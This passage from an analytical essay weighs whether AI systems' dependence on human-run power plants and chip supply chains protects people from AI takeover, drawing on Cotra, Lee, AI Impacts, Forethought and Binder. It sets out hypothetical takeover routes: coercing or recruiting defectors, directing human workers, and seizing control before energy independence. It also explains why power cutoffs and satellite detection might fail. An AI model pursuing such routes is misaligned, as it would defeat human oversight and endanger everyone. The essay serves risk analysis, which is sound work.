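In a later article for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of AI production, which includes power plants and chip factories. Production reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it going without people, "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. An AI population at adequacy might survive without people but grow very slowly. The growth limits for a fully automated economy assume something close to supremacy.

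A one-gigawatt base with full energy closure would already be independent of the grid, so the 14 years in the table are not years of dependence on human-run power. The base would still be tiny compared with the human economy, which would give people time to respond, but they could no longer stop it by withholding electricity. How long it would rely on human-run power before that point depends mainly on when robots can do the work and make their own replacements.

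### The case for dependence as protection

The argument that an AI's dependence on human-run power protects people is most convincing against an AI that would kill everyone suddenly. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues that even a very capable transformative AI (TAI) would be risking its own survival if it had never tested whether it could run the whole supply chain. The AI could try to coerce or persuade the people with the necessary skills, but they are spread around the world, and AI Impacts thinks that gaining the cooperation of all of them would be much harder than persuading a small, selected group.

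In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives reasons to expect this dependence to last. Even if robots did 99 per cent of the work in mining, logging and cable repair, somebody would have to be at each site to do the rest. He guesses that this would take anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions of people. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

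Energy could also give people a way to control an AI without understanding its goals. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that people can copy software and smuggle chips, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and often several permits. Controlling its power supply might therefore still work after controls on software or chips fail.

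Rapid expansion would be even harder to hide than a data centre. A solar base with an average output of one gigawatt would cover about 50 square kilometres and need mines, smelters and roads. At the fastest rate possible with present technology, the base would take almost five years to grow tenfold, giving governments several chances to investigate or intervene.

### Why takeover might come before energy closure

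An AI that wanted control would not have to kill the people it depended on. Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people AI systems need. Cotra and Lee agree that the number is probably in the tens of millions now. Cotra argues that if automation reduced it to thousands or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal.

AI systems could also direct human workers long before robots replaced them. Lee thinks it could be technically possible to run a society this way, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions, a decade or more before full automation, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Forethought expects less extreme versions to be profitable. It estimates that AI direction could roughly double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms, and that former office workers moving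 into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these might raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over most of the work. People could therefore build much of an automated industry as part of their ordinary jobs, without intending to help an AI take control.

Companies and governments would have strong reasons to let this happen. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, and that if the United States gave them up, China could soon have a much larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Binder is writing about competition between people, not AI takeover, but the same incentives could lead people to build a self-sufficient industry and give AI systems control of it.

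This weakens the argument from visibility. Satellites can easily detect a new solar field, but people can't tell from its size whether the AI systems that run it would accept human control. Detection helps people only if they recognise a danger and agree to act, and a profitable, legal project would have many defenders.

People's leverage also depends on whether they could tolerate the effects of cutting off AI's power. AI still uses only a small share of the world's electricity, so a shutdown would leave most other electricity users unaffected. As AI systems come to run factories, transport and the grid itself, a shutdown would do more harm to the people who ordered it. In Cotra's final stage of automation, every country relies entirely on an automated military, and she thinks AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to.

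These replies do not show that an AI could safely abandon human-run power today. Without people, fuel deliveries and the grid would soon fail, and an AI would lose most of its electricity. But an AI's dependence on people offers much less protection if it takes control while they keep running the power plants.

The faster an automated industry expanded, the less warning people would get. With present technology, it would probably need many years to rival the human economy, even after it became independent. Light solar film could shorten this to months, but someone would first have to build the film factories, robots and chip plants. Building them would still depend on human-run industry, so this would be the last stage at which people could prevent independence by withholding power and equipment.
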